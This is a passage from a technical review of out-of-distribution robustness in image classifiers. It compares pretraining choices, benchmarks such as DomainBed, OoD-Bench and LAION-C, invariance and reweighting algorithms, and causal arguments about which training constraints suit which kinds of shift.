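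The networks were ResNet-50s and vision transformers (ViTs) pretrained on ImageNet or ImageNet-21K. Some learned from class labels. Others learned from the images alone, either by MoCo, a contrastive method, or by MAE, which hides patches of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them. With ordinary training and standard augmentation, the results were:

| Pretrained network | Waterbirds | FMoW | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | DomainNet |
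|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 80.7 | 34.9 | 85.5 | 32.2 | 40.9 |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 76.3 | 34.5 | 90.1 | 38.9 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo on ImageNet | 82.5 | 36.4 | 90.9 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| ViT, MoCo on ImageNet | 84.7 | 36.2 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 47.5 |
| ViT, MAE on ImageNet | 81.7 | 39.1 | 93.7 | 28.4 | 43.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K labels | 82.9 | 37.2 | 93.7 | 40.9 | 49.8 |
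| ViT, ImageNet-21K labels | 88.5 | 37.9 | 93.9 | 39.0 | 47.4 |

The figures are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and FMoW, macro F1 for iWildCam, and OOD accuracy for the other two, so they can be compared only within a column.

The best network depended on the dataset. The ViT pretrained with ImageNet-21K labels was clearly best on Waterbirds, which tests a spurious correlation. MAE did best on FMoW, where the training set has 34,816 satellite images from Europe but only 1,582 from Africa. The ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet-21K labels did best on iWildCam and DomainNet, which test on new locations and new styles, respectively.

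The type of shift doesn't fully explain these changes. Camelyon17 and iWildCam both test on places absent from training, yet MAE was nearly the best on the first and the worst on the second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of image. Tissue slides and satellite pictures have detail everywhere and no single main object, so a network that has learned to reconstruct patches may have useful features for them. Recognising an animal at a new camera may depend more on knowledge of objects, which class labels teach. They therefore recommend MAE for images like slides and satellite pictures, and pretraining on as large a labelled collection as possible for images of objects. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing them, and it rests on only two datasets of each kind, plus Waterbirds.

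The larger pretraining set helped the ResNet-50 on all five datasets, by 2.2 to 8.9 points. Its effect on ImageNet-R was negligible, but on DomainNet the networks were also fine-tuned on five styles before being tested on the sixth, which may explain the difference. Wiles and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining helped little on Camelyon17, but they compared a pretrained network with one trained from scratch. All seven of these networks had some pretraining, so their high scores on Camelyon17 don't contradict that finding.

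On Camelyon17, accuracy varied by up to 8.4 points with the choice of pretrained network, but by only 1.1 points across five training methods when averaged over the pretrained networks. Comparing algorithms that all start from one pretrained network can therefore leave out a more important decision, which is what network to start from.

### Size, attention and training data

Newer architectures are often larger than older ones, use attention, and come with more pretraining data, so two popular networks in a comparison can differ in all three ways.

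With the data fixed, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a larger ResNet clearly helped on renditions but attention modules did not. Wiles and colleagues also kept the data fixed, and their ViT did best on only one of six datasets. For CLIP, Fang and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that neither architecture nor size affected effective robustness. A larger network may still gain OOD accuracy by becoming more accurate in general.

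In Liu and colleagues' table, the ranking of the ViT and the ResNet-50 reversed on both DomainNet and Waterbirds when the pretraining data changed. When both were pretrained on the same images with ImageNet labels, the ViT was ahead by 6.8 points on DomainNet and behind by 4.4 on Waterbirds. When both were pretrained with ImageNet-21K labels, it was behind by 2.4 on DomainNet and ahead by 5.6 on Waterbirds. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of attention either, since the ViT has more than three times as many parameters and the pretrained networks came from different teams with different training recipes.

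Comparisons across public collections of models control for even fewer variables. In *LAION-C*, a test of unfamiliar distortions, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report 67.5% accuracy for EVA-G, a very large transformer, and 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The two models differ in size, use of attention, image resolution and training data, so the 47.6-point difference cannot be attributed to any one of these.

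A few pairs in the same list are more closely matched. A large ViT and a large ConvNeXt (a convolutional network without attention), both pretrained with CLIP on LAION images, scored 57.3% and 54.8%. This 2.5-point difference is smaller than the 3 points that Li and colleagues designed the test to detect. A much smaller ViT with similar pretraining scored 36.4%. These scores suggest that size matters more than attention on these distortions, although even these pairs differ somewhat in resolution and fine-tuning.

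### Old tests and web-scale models

If coverage explains much of a web-trained network's success, the older tests may no longer measure what their designers intended. The experiment that used only photographs for training is strong evidence of this for renditions. ImageNet-R still shows whether such a network can recognise a drawing, but it provides little evidence of how the network would handle a style it has never seen.

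Li and colleagues make the same argument about ImageNet-C. Blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, and they easily found LAION images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. This evidence is less direct than the evidence for renditions, because they did not retrain models without such images. ImageNet-C is also still informative about how models rank. Across 40 models, its ranking agreed fairly well with that of LAION-C (rank correlation 0.66).

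LAION-C replaces the familiar corruptions with six artificial ones that are rare on the web. For example, "mosaic" rebuilds a picture from small tiles of other pictures, "glitched" shifts strips of the image and its colour channels, and "stickers" covers most of the object with patches from other photographs. The task is to sort images into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair. Average accuracies over five levels of severity, in per cent, include:

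| Distortion | Large ViT | Same ViT after training on the distortions | GPT-4o | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 42.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 45.4 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 65.1 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 80.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 54.2 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 |

Although the ViT was pretrained on two billion LAION images and classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly, its accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar distortions. Scores were low partly because Li and colleagues set the highest severity so that either people or a smaller ViT could only guess. Training on the distortions removed most of the errors, which shows that the distorted pictures still contained enough information and, again, how much it helps for training data to cover the distortions.

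The best models nevertheless matched or beat the best of 19 people on average. Li and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes used bits of background around a hidden object. The general-purpose models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so their scores may not predict well how current models would do.

Tests with artificial distortions also do little to predict robustness in specialised uses. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a test that uses a language model to propose realistic image corruptions for a particular setting. Across six real-world domains, the robustness of CLIP-type models varied substantially. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists medical images, charts, documents, screenshots and unusual lighting or viewpoints as settings where models that do well on everyday photographs may fail badly. This general warning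 is consistent with the evidence on coverage, but the paper does not estimate the size of the losses.

### What fine-tuning preserves

Fine-tuning a pretrained network can reduce its robustness. Fang and colleagues cite work in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP-type models improves ID accuracy but significantly lowers OOD and zero-shot accuracy. A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes every weight to suit a narrow dataset, and nothing in that dataset pushes the network to retain what it learned about other images.

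Fine-tuning does not always remove all the robustness gained in pretraining. The Instagram network still recognised three-quarters of renditions after fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), earlier work found that keeping CLIP's contrastive loss during fine-tuning works better than switching to the usual classification loss.

Another option is to leave the original weights unchanged. *Few Shots Text to Image Retrieval* (2026) describes doing this by training small added modules, called adapters, or by learning only the text prompt that goes with the images. *Towards Compatible Fine-tuning for Vision-Language Model Updates* (2024) compared four prompt-learning methods, each tuned on 16 images per ImageNet class. All four beat zero-shot CLIP by 1.2 to 3.2 points on average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. These test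 sets all use ImageNet classes, so the result may not carry over to a hospital that tunes CLIP on its own slides and then buys a new scanner.

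## Invariance and reweighting algorithms on different shifts

Unlike augmentation and pretraining, domain-generalization algorithms and reweighting methods keep the same training images and change the training objective. They need extra information about each image, such as which hospital it came from. Most comparisons include at least one of four such algorithms: DANN, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO.

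### What the four algorithms optimize

A network consists of φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a label. R_e is the average loss in training environment e, such as one hospital. When the environments are the same size, empirical risk minimization (ERM) minimizes the sum of R_e over all training environments.

DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) looks for features that do not reveal the environment. It adds a discriminator d, a small network that guesses from the features where an image came from. If L_env is the discriminator's loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty, the objective is

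min over φ, w of max over d of [Σ_e R_e(w∘φ) − λ L_env(d∘φ)]

The two networks take turns updating. The discriminator updates to lower L_env, and the main network updates to raise it while keeping its own loss on the labels low. If the main network fully succeeds, the discriminator can do no better than chance.

CORAL (correlation alignment) asks for less. It computes the covariance matrix C_e of the features in each environment, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. It then penalizes differences between environments:

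Σ_e R_e(w∘φ) + λ Σ_{e<e′} ‖C_e − C_e′‖²

CORAL constrains the network less than DANN does, because two sets of features can have the same covariances and still differ in other ways. CORAL is also simpler to train because it needs no second network.

IRM (invariant risk minimization) allows the features to differ between environments. It requires that one classifier be the best possible classifier in every environment:

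min over φ, w of Σ_e R_e(w∘φ), where w minimizes R_e(w∘φ) for every e

Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and green handwritten digits in two classes, illustrates the idea. Colour matches the label for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Shape matches the label for 75% of images in every environment, because the dataset's designers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images. A classifier that relies on colour should be 90% confident in the first training environment and 80% confident in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. A classifier that relies on shape should be 75% confident in both, which satisfies the constraint.

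Solving the constrained problem exactly is too hard for a large network, so IRM instead multiplies the network's outputs by a number s and adds a penalty for the slope of R_e with respect to s at s = 1. A slope of zero means that making the network slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

Group DRO makes no demand on the features. It minimizes the loss of the worst group g:

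min over f of max over g of E_g[ℓ(f(x), y)]

During training, it keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss, so that they influence the next update more.

DANN, CORAL and IRM need at least two training environments and a record of which one each image came from. Hospitals usually have that record. Group DRO needs a group label for each image, but studies define groups differently, so results for "Group DRO" can describe quite different uses of the algorithm. In the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the groups are the training environments. Sagawa and colleagues used combinations of label and nuisance attribute, such as waterbirds on land, which someone usually has to annotate.

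### DomainBed

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) observes that most methods of this kind beat ERM on toy problems such as Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared set of code and datasets, to test whether these methods also beat ERM on realistic problems. The preprint covered nine algorithms. The ICLR 2021 version covers fourteen, including ERM and the four above, and reports on 58,000 trained models.

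DomainBed has seven image datasets. One has coloured digits and another has rotated digits. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has photographs of wild animals taken at different camera locations. Each environment in turn serves as the test environment. For each algorithm and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they repeated the whole procedure three times.

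They chose among the 20 settings by three different rules. The first uses held-back images from the training environments. The second, leave-one-domain-out validation, trains without one of the training environments, tests on it, and repeats this for each of them. The third uses images from the test environment, which a real user would not have, so the researchers treat it only as a reference. The average accuracies over the seven datasets, in per cent, include:

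| Algorithm | Selected on training environments | Selected by leaving one environment out | Selected on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of the model-selection rules. Their own results slightly contradict this, because CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. They found no statistically significant improvement, but with only three repetitions, a test can easily miss a difference of that size. Their practical advice to use ERM or CORAL fits the results better than that conclusion does.

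The published version also weakens the earlier result on PACS, where ERM scored 85.5% and the best result from previous work on the updated list was 87.8%. ERM still had a higher average over the four benchmarks in the main comparison with previous work, at 81.9% versus 81.6%.

The choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. On the five non-digit datasets, replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by an average of 5.3 points. CORAL's lead over ERM across all seven datasets was 0.9 points under the first selection rule. Researchers who test a new algorithm on a larger network than its competitors could easily mistake the network's effect for the algorithm's.

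The averages were also likely to be similar because many of the algorithms reduce to ERM when the penalty λ is zero, and the hyperparameter search could choose a very small penalty. When an algorithm scores well below ERM, the cause is therefore often poor model selection or a search that tried too few weak penalties.

The gap between IRM and ERM varied by dataset. Under the first selection rule, IRM was 1.2 points behind ERM on average, and DomainNet alone accounts for 1.0 of those points (33.9% against 40.9%). On Colored MNIST, IRM led ERM by 0.5 points when the validation images came from the training environments, and by 9.9 points when they came from the test environment. The first rule favours networks that rely on colour, because colour is as useful on the validation images as on the training images. IRM may have produced better networks that this rule did not select.

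DomainBed gives good evidence that these algorithms seldom help with changes of style or place. It gives much less evidence about spurious correlation, which only one of its datasets was built to test. Wiles and colleagues later found larger gains from pretraining and learned augmentation. DANN had the best record among the domain-generalization algorithms in their study.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

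Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) suggested in *OoD-Bench* that DomainBed's averages combine two kinds of shift that call for different algorithms. In diversity shift, the test data contain features that the training data lack, or the reverse. In correlation shift, both contain the same features, but the features go with different labels in each.

Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, such as colour, and let p and q be the training and test distributions. Ye and colleagues divide the values of z into a set S, which occur in only one of the two distributions, and a set T, which occur in both. They define

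D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

The coloured ellipses, hearts and squares from Wiles and colleagues are good test cases. If blue is missing from training but makes up a third of the test images, D_div is 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.17, and D_cor is 0. If 94% of red shapes in training are ellipses, and the other two colours are tied to the other two shapes just as closely, D_cor is 0.61 and D_div is 0.

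Low-data drift scores 0 on both measures. If blue makes up 3% of training images and a third of test images, it occurs in both distributions, so it adds nothing to D_div. Among blue images, each shape is as likely in training as in test, so blue adds nothing to D_cor either. Ye and colleagues describe the three shifts of Wiles and colleagues as very similar to their own two, but their formulas do not detect low-data drift, which is one of the three.

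For real images, nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two values as follows:

1. Train a network to tell whether an image, together with its label, comes from the training or the test environment.
2. Take the eight features that the network uses for this, and estimate how common each combination of values is in each environment.
3. Assign combinations that are practically absent from one environment to S, and those that are reasonably common in both to T.
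4. Approximate the two integrals from 10,000 sampled points.

The procedure needs labelled images from the test environment. Someone who has not yet collected any cannot use it to choose an algorithm. The estimates for some of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
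| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Most datasets lie close to one axis, which supports the distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift. The exact values are less reliable. The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1 and has an error bar of 0.80. The low diversity shift on ImageNet-R is also surprising, since PACS, which has a similar change of style, scores 0.81. ImageNetV2 scores nearly as high on correlation shift as Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses. ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class, so noise in the estimates may look like a real change in the relation between features and labels.

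Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other algorithms on four datasets with mainly diversity shift (the first three in the table and Camelyon17) and three with mainly correlation shift. In their version of CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and most blond people in the training set are women. In NICO, the task is to tell animals from vehicles. The training animals appear mostly in forests and on grass, while the test animals appear mostly on snow and beaches.

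On each dataset, an algorithm scores +1 if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if it is below, and 0 otherwise. Results for the four main algorithms and four others are below, with accuracies in per cent. MMD matches whole distributions of features, RSC hides the features that a network relies on most, SagNet discourages reliance on style, and VREx penalizes differences in loss between environments.

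| Algorithm | Diversity score | Average accuracy, diversity | Correlation score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 71.1 | −1 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7 | −1 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4 | −2 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 |
| CORAL | 0 | 69.5 | −1 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 |
| ERM | 0 | 70.5 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3 | 0 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
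| VREx | −1 | 70.0 | +1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| Group DRO | −1 | 68.9 | +1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| DANN | −2 | 69.6 | −3 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 |

No algorithm beat ERM on both kinds of shift. RSC, MMD and SagNet scored above ERM on diversity shift and below it on correlation shift, while VREx and Group DRO did the opposite.

The scores make this reversal look stronger than it is because they don't reflect the size of each difference. On PACS, ERM's error bar was 0.0, so CORAL earned a full point for being 0.1 percentage points more accurate. MMD lost 4.3 percentage points on Terra Incognita and gained only a fraction of a percentage point on each of the other three diversity-shift datasets. Its average accuracy was therefore below ERM's, but it still scored +2.

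The advantage of VREx and Group DRO on correlation shift comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Guessing would score about 50% on that dataset's two classes, so Group DRO's 32.5% means the network still follows the wrong colour. On CelebA and NICO, both algorithms were within ERM's error bar. Of the 15 algorithms, only RSC exceeded that error bar on either dataset. It did so on NICO, although it is supposed to suit the other kind of shift.

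Model selection also helped the algorithms on Colored MNIST and CelebA, because Ye and colleagues used validation images from the test environment for these two datasets. IRM beat ERM by 30.3 points on Colored MNIST, but DomainBed's results suggest that much of this lead could disappear without such images.

A small extra experiment agrees with the scores. When Ye and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNetV2, ERM reached 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%. They expected this order because they had measured mainly correlation shift on ImageNetV2. But RSC may be worse at ImageNet in general, which we can't rule out because they did not report accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

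*OoD-Bench* therefore supports the cautious conclusion that a good result on one kind of shift is no reason to expect a good result on the other. It gives weaker evidence that one group of algorithms is reliably better for correlation shift in realistic images.

### Four subpopulation shifts

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, emphasized reweighting more. They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, training more than 10,000 models. They looked mainly at accuracy in the worst group rather than average accuracy.

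They divide an input x into core features x_core, which determine the label y, and attributes a, such as background or a patient's sex. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

Yang and colleagues assume that the first factor is the same in training and testing. Changes in the other two produce four basic shifts. Spurious correlation makes the second factor large for attributes that correlate with the label in training. Attribute imbalance, which corresponds to low-data drift, lowers a model's confidence on inputs with rare attributes. In attribute generalization, which corresponds to unseen data shift, the second factor is uninformative because the attribute never occurs in training. Class imbalance, which Wiles and colleagues did not study separately, changes P(y). Some labels are rare in training, so the model predicts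 them too seldom.

In the main experiments, the algorithms had no attribute labels in training or validation, so Group DRO treated each class as a group, and Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-class accuracy. The main results leave out IRM, CORAL and MMD, so they are mostly a test of reweighting and related methods.

Yang and colleagues found consistent gains over ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, little improvement under attribute imbalance, and none under attribute generalization, where results often got worse. Many of their datasets combine several shifts, but they classify each of the six below as having only one. CRT and DFR train the whole network, then retrain only its last layer on balanced data. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

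| Dataset | Shift | ERM | Group DRO | CRT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Class imbalance | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | Attribute generalization | 76.8 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 74.4 |
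| Living17 (unseen kinds of animal) | Attribute generalization | 27.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.3 |

The gains on the first two datasets are modest. They were much larger where class imbalance coincided with another shift. DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0%, and Group DRO raised it from 41.7% to 74.7% on CheXpert, another set of chest X-rays. The algorithms could balance only the classes in these experiments, so some of the apparent progress on spurious correlation may be progress on class imbalance. MetaShift is a fairer test of spurious correlation alone, but it is only one dataset.

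The prospects for attribute generalization also look slightly better than Yang and colleagues suggest. On Living17, ReWeightCRT, a variant of CRT, reached 33.1%, 5.4 points more than ERM. Reweighting alone gave the same result as ERM on that dataset, so the gain can't come from balancing the classes. It may come from retraining the last layer or from a lucky choice of settings, and it did not recur on the other datasets with this shift.

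To see which part of the network needed correcting, Yang and colleagues balanced the data either when training the features or when training the last layer. The changes in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in points, were:

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
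| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, ERM seems to learn useful features but combine them badly. A new last layer can correct this with little compute. Under attribute imbalance, the features need to improve, so a new last layer does not help. Under attribute generalization, where the training data have no examples of the new attribute to balance, neither approach helped.

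Group DRO improved greatly when attribute labels were available in training, while ERM and JTT, which do not use them, stayed about the same. Someone with such labels should therefore expect Group DRO to perform better than it did in the main results.

Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy was associated with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct, and worst-case precision is that share for the label where it is lowest. For example, a model that predicts a rare disease more readily misses fewer patients who have it but wrongly flags more people who don't have it.

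### Several spurious cues at once

Waterbirds contains one deliberate spurious correlation, between bird and background. To study what happens when there are two, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They placed cars on city or country backgrounds and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

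Both cues match in 90.25% of training images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000 images. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* notes that the two classes are equally common, unlike in Waterbirds, so balancing classes cannot help.

When both the background and another object in an image can mislead a classifier, worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the group where both do. Li and colleagues therefore measured the drop in accuracy separately for a misleading background, a misleading object, and both. They tested general augmentation, augmentation aimed at particular cues, methods such as Group DRO that use labels for the cues, and methods such as JTT that try to infer those labels. Many of these methods reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on the other.

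This can happen with Group DRO because of how the data is structured. If the data has labels for the backgrounds but not the objects, Group DRO can give more weight to images of urban cars in the country, but 95% of those images still contain an urban object. The object remains an easy clue, and it is now more useful than the background.

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learn to associate the watermark with cartons. When Li and colleagues put a transparent watermark on every validation image, the overall accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

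Training a ResNet-50 on images repainted in other styles reduces its reliance on texture. Adding the watermark raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, 12 more than for the ordinary network, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark. But the ImageNet validation set has only 50 cartons, so the 12-point difference amounts to six images. Across all classes, the watermark lowered its accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network. This example is therefore mixed evidence that suppressing one cue strengthens reliance on another.

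Larger pretraining sets reduced the problem but did not remove it. A large vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images lost 3.1 points overall. CLIP networks without fine-tuning still became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons, and the web images in LAION also include watermarked cartons. Broad pretraining data can evidently contain spurious correlations as well as examples of drawings and blur.

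### A theory and newer tests

Later work has addressed the question of several cues but has not settled it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that researchers seldom compare related methods, partly because the methods assume different information. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for transformers, states that it is unknown how several cues interact.

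*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives when removing one cue makes a model do worse on a group. The model is linear, and the cues are independent given the label. If a cue matches the label with probability u in training, its strength is log(u / (1 − u)). A group's score is the strength of the core feature, plus the strengths of the cues that point to the right label, minus the strengths of those that point to the wrong one. The model classifies the group correctly if this score is above zero. Removing a cue, for instance by giving every training image a random background, removes its strength from the score.

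Suppose that the two cues in UrbanCars each match the label 95% of the time, a strength of 2.94, and that the visible shape of the car matches it 90% of the time, a strength of 2.20. The rule then gives these scores:

| Misleading cues | Nothing removed | Background removed | Both cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Background only | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Object only | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
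| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

At first, the model correctly classifies cars where only the object is misleading, because the background and the object cancel out and the prediction depends on the car's shape. Once the background cue is gone, the object outweighs the shape and the model gets these cars wrong. The group where both cues mislead improves from −3.69 to −0.75, but worst-group accuracy doesn't change until both cues are gone. Measuring only worst-group accuracy would therefore miss the harm to the group where only the object is misleading.

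In simulations of this linear model, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. The figure fell to 35% when Alavi changed the cues in only half of the training images, so the prediction depends heavily on removing a cue completely. Alavi also reports the predicted pattern in deep networks, where cues may not be independent or additive.

Alavi's PEEL method, which builds on this theory, looks for cues that affect a network's predictions, edits them in the training images and trains again. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a version given a ready-made library of the edits needed for each benchmark beat methods that use group labels. The library is also valuable information, so the comparison does not show that PEEL needs less information than Group DRO. When a generative model made the edits instead, PEEL still beat ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

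Bad edits may explain part of that loss. If an edit changes the car but keeps the old label, the network trains on a mislabelled example. In one simulation with otherwise noiseless data, a single such error among 1,000 training examples eventually reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, although regularization made the model more tolerant of errors. Using automatic edits instead of group labels therefore replaces some of the work of labelling images with the work of checking edits.

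## Why one training constraint cannot suit every shift

Poor tuning and small datasets could explain part of the mixed record of domain-generalization algorithms. Kaur, Kiciman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that some failures would remain even with good tuning and larger datasets. Many of the algorithms enforce one fixed statistical independence, such as requiring features to be independent of the hospital the data came from. But which independence a robust predictor satisfies depends on why the nuisance attribute and the label are associated.

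### A rule that forbids the perfect predictor

Let y be the label, a a nuisance attribute and f the model's prediction, and let ⊥ mean "is statistically independent of". Two rules are common:

f ⊥ a

f ⊥ a | y

One constraint requires the model to predict each class equally often for every value of an attribute. A second requires this only among examples with the same label. DANN applies the first constraint to the model's features.

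Suppose that label and attribute are both binary and balanced, and that they agree in 90% of training cases. The percentages of training examples are:

| | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 45 | 5 |
| y = 1 | 5 | 45 |

A model that copies the attribute is 90% accurate in training and 50% accurate on a balanced test set, where each of the four combinations of label and attribute makes up 25% of the examples. Both rules forbid this shortcut, but the first also forbids the perfect predictor, f = y, because it predicts positive for 90% of examples with a = 1 and only 10% of those with a = 0.

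To find the best accuracy the first rule allows, let p be the share of positive predictions, which has to be the same in both groups. When a = 1, 90% of examples are positive, so at least 0.9 − p of the predictions are wrong. When a = 0, at least p − 0.1 are wrong. For any p between 0.1 and 0.9, the average error is therefore at least

½ [(0.9 − p) + (p − 0.1)] = 0.4

Values of p outside that range give lower training accuracy, so the maximum is 60%. A model can reach this by predicting the positive class half the time in each group. When a = 1, it correctly classifies 5/9 of the positives and all the negatives. When a = 0, it correctly classifies all the positives but labels 4/9 of the negatives as positive. On the balanced test, it classifies 7/9 of each group correctly, or about 78%.

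The first rule still beats copying the attribute by 28 points on the balanced test. But the second rule permits the perfect predictor, which scores 100% on both distributions.

The loss of accuracy grows with the strength of the correlation between label and attribute. If the two agree in a share q of training cases, with q at least one half, the first rule limits accuracy to 1.5 − q. The limit is 90% at 60% agreement and 100% when there is no correlation.

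### Four relations between attribute and label

Kaur and colleagues show why always conditioning on the label would also be a mistake. They describe the data with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Hidden causal features c, such as a digit's shape, determine the label, possibly with some noise. These features and the nuisance attributes together produce the image. A change in how often each attribute value occurs with each label would not affect a predictor that used only c, so training should enforce the constraints that c itself satisfies.

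Kaur and colleagues distinguish four cases. The examples in this table are only illustrations:

| Relation | Example | Is c independent of a? | Is c independent of a, given y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Someone rotates each digit at random | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | Someone colours each digit according to its label | No | Yes |
| Confounded | The type of product affects both the tone of a review and its helpfulness votes | Yes | No |
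| Selected | A collector keeps mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land | No | Yes |

In the causal case, the arrows run from shape to label to colour. Shape is related to colour only through the label, so it gives no further information about colour once the label is known. The same is true in the selected case, because the collector chooses which photographs to keep based on the label and the background, and the causal features affect that choice only through the label.

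The confounded case is different because the label has two separate causes, the causal features and a hidden common cause that also affects the attribute. The causal features and the attribute are unrelated overall but become related among examples with the same label. For example, if a badly written review still got many helpfulness votes, another cause probably explains them.

### When conditioning on the label does harm

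*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses product reviews to illustrate confounding. The task is to predict from a review's text whether readers will find it helpful, and the prediction should not depend on whether the review is positive. Book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers and more generous with helpfulness votes, which would make positive reviews look more helpful.

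Some invented numbers show what happens under each rule. Suppose that every book review is positive and every clothing review negative, that half the reviews of each kind are well written, and that the two kinds are equally common. The percentages that readers find helpful are:

| | Clothing (negative) | Books (positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly written | 10 | 40 |
| Well written | 60 | 90 |

Predicting "helpful" for all well-written reviews and no others gives 75% accuracy. It also satisfies the first rule, because half the reviews of each tone are predicted "helpful". No other predictor is more accurate, even one that also uses the tone.

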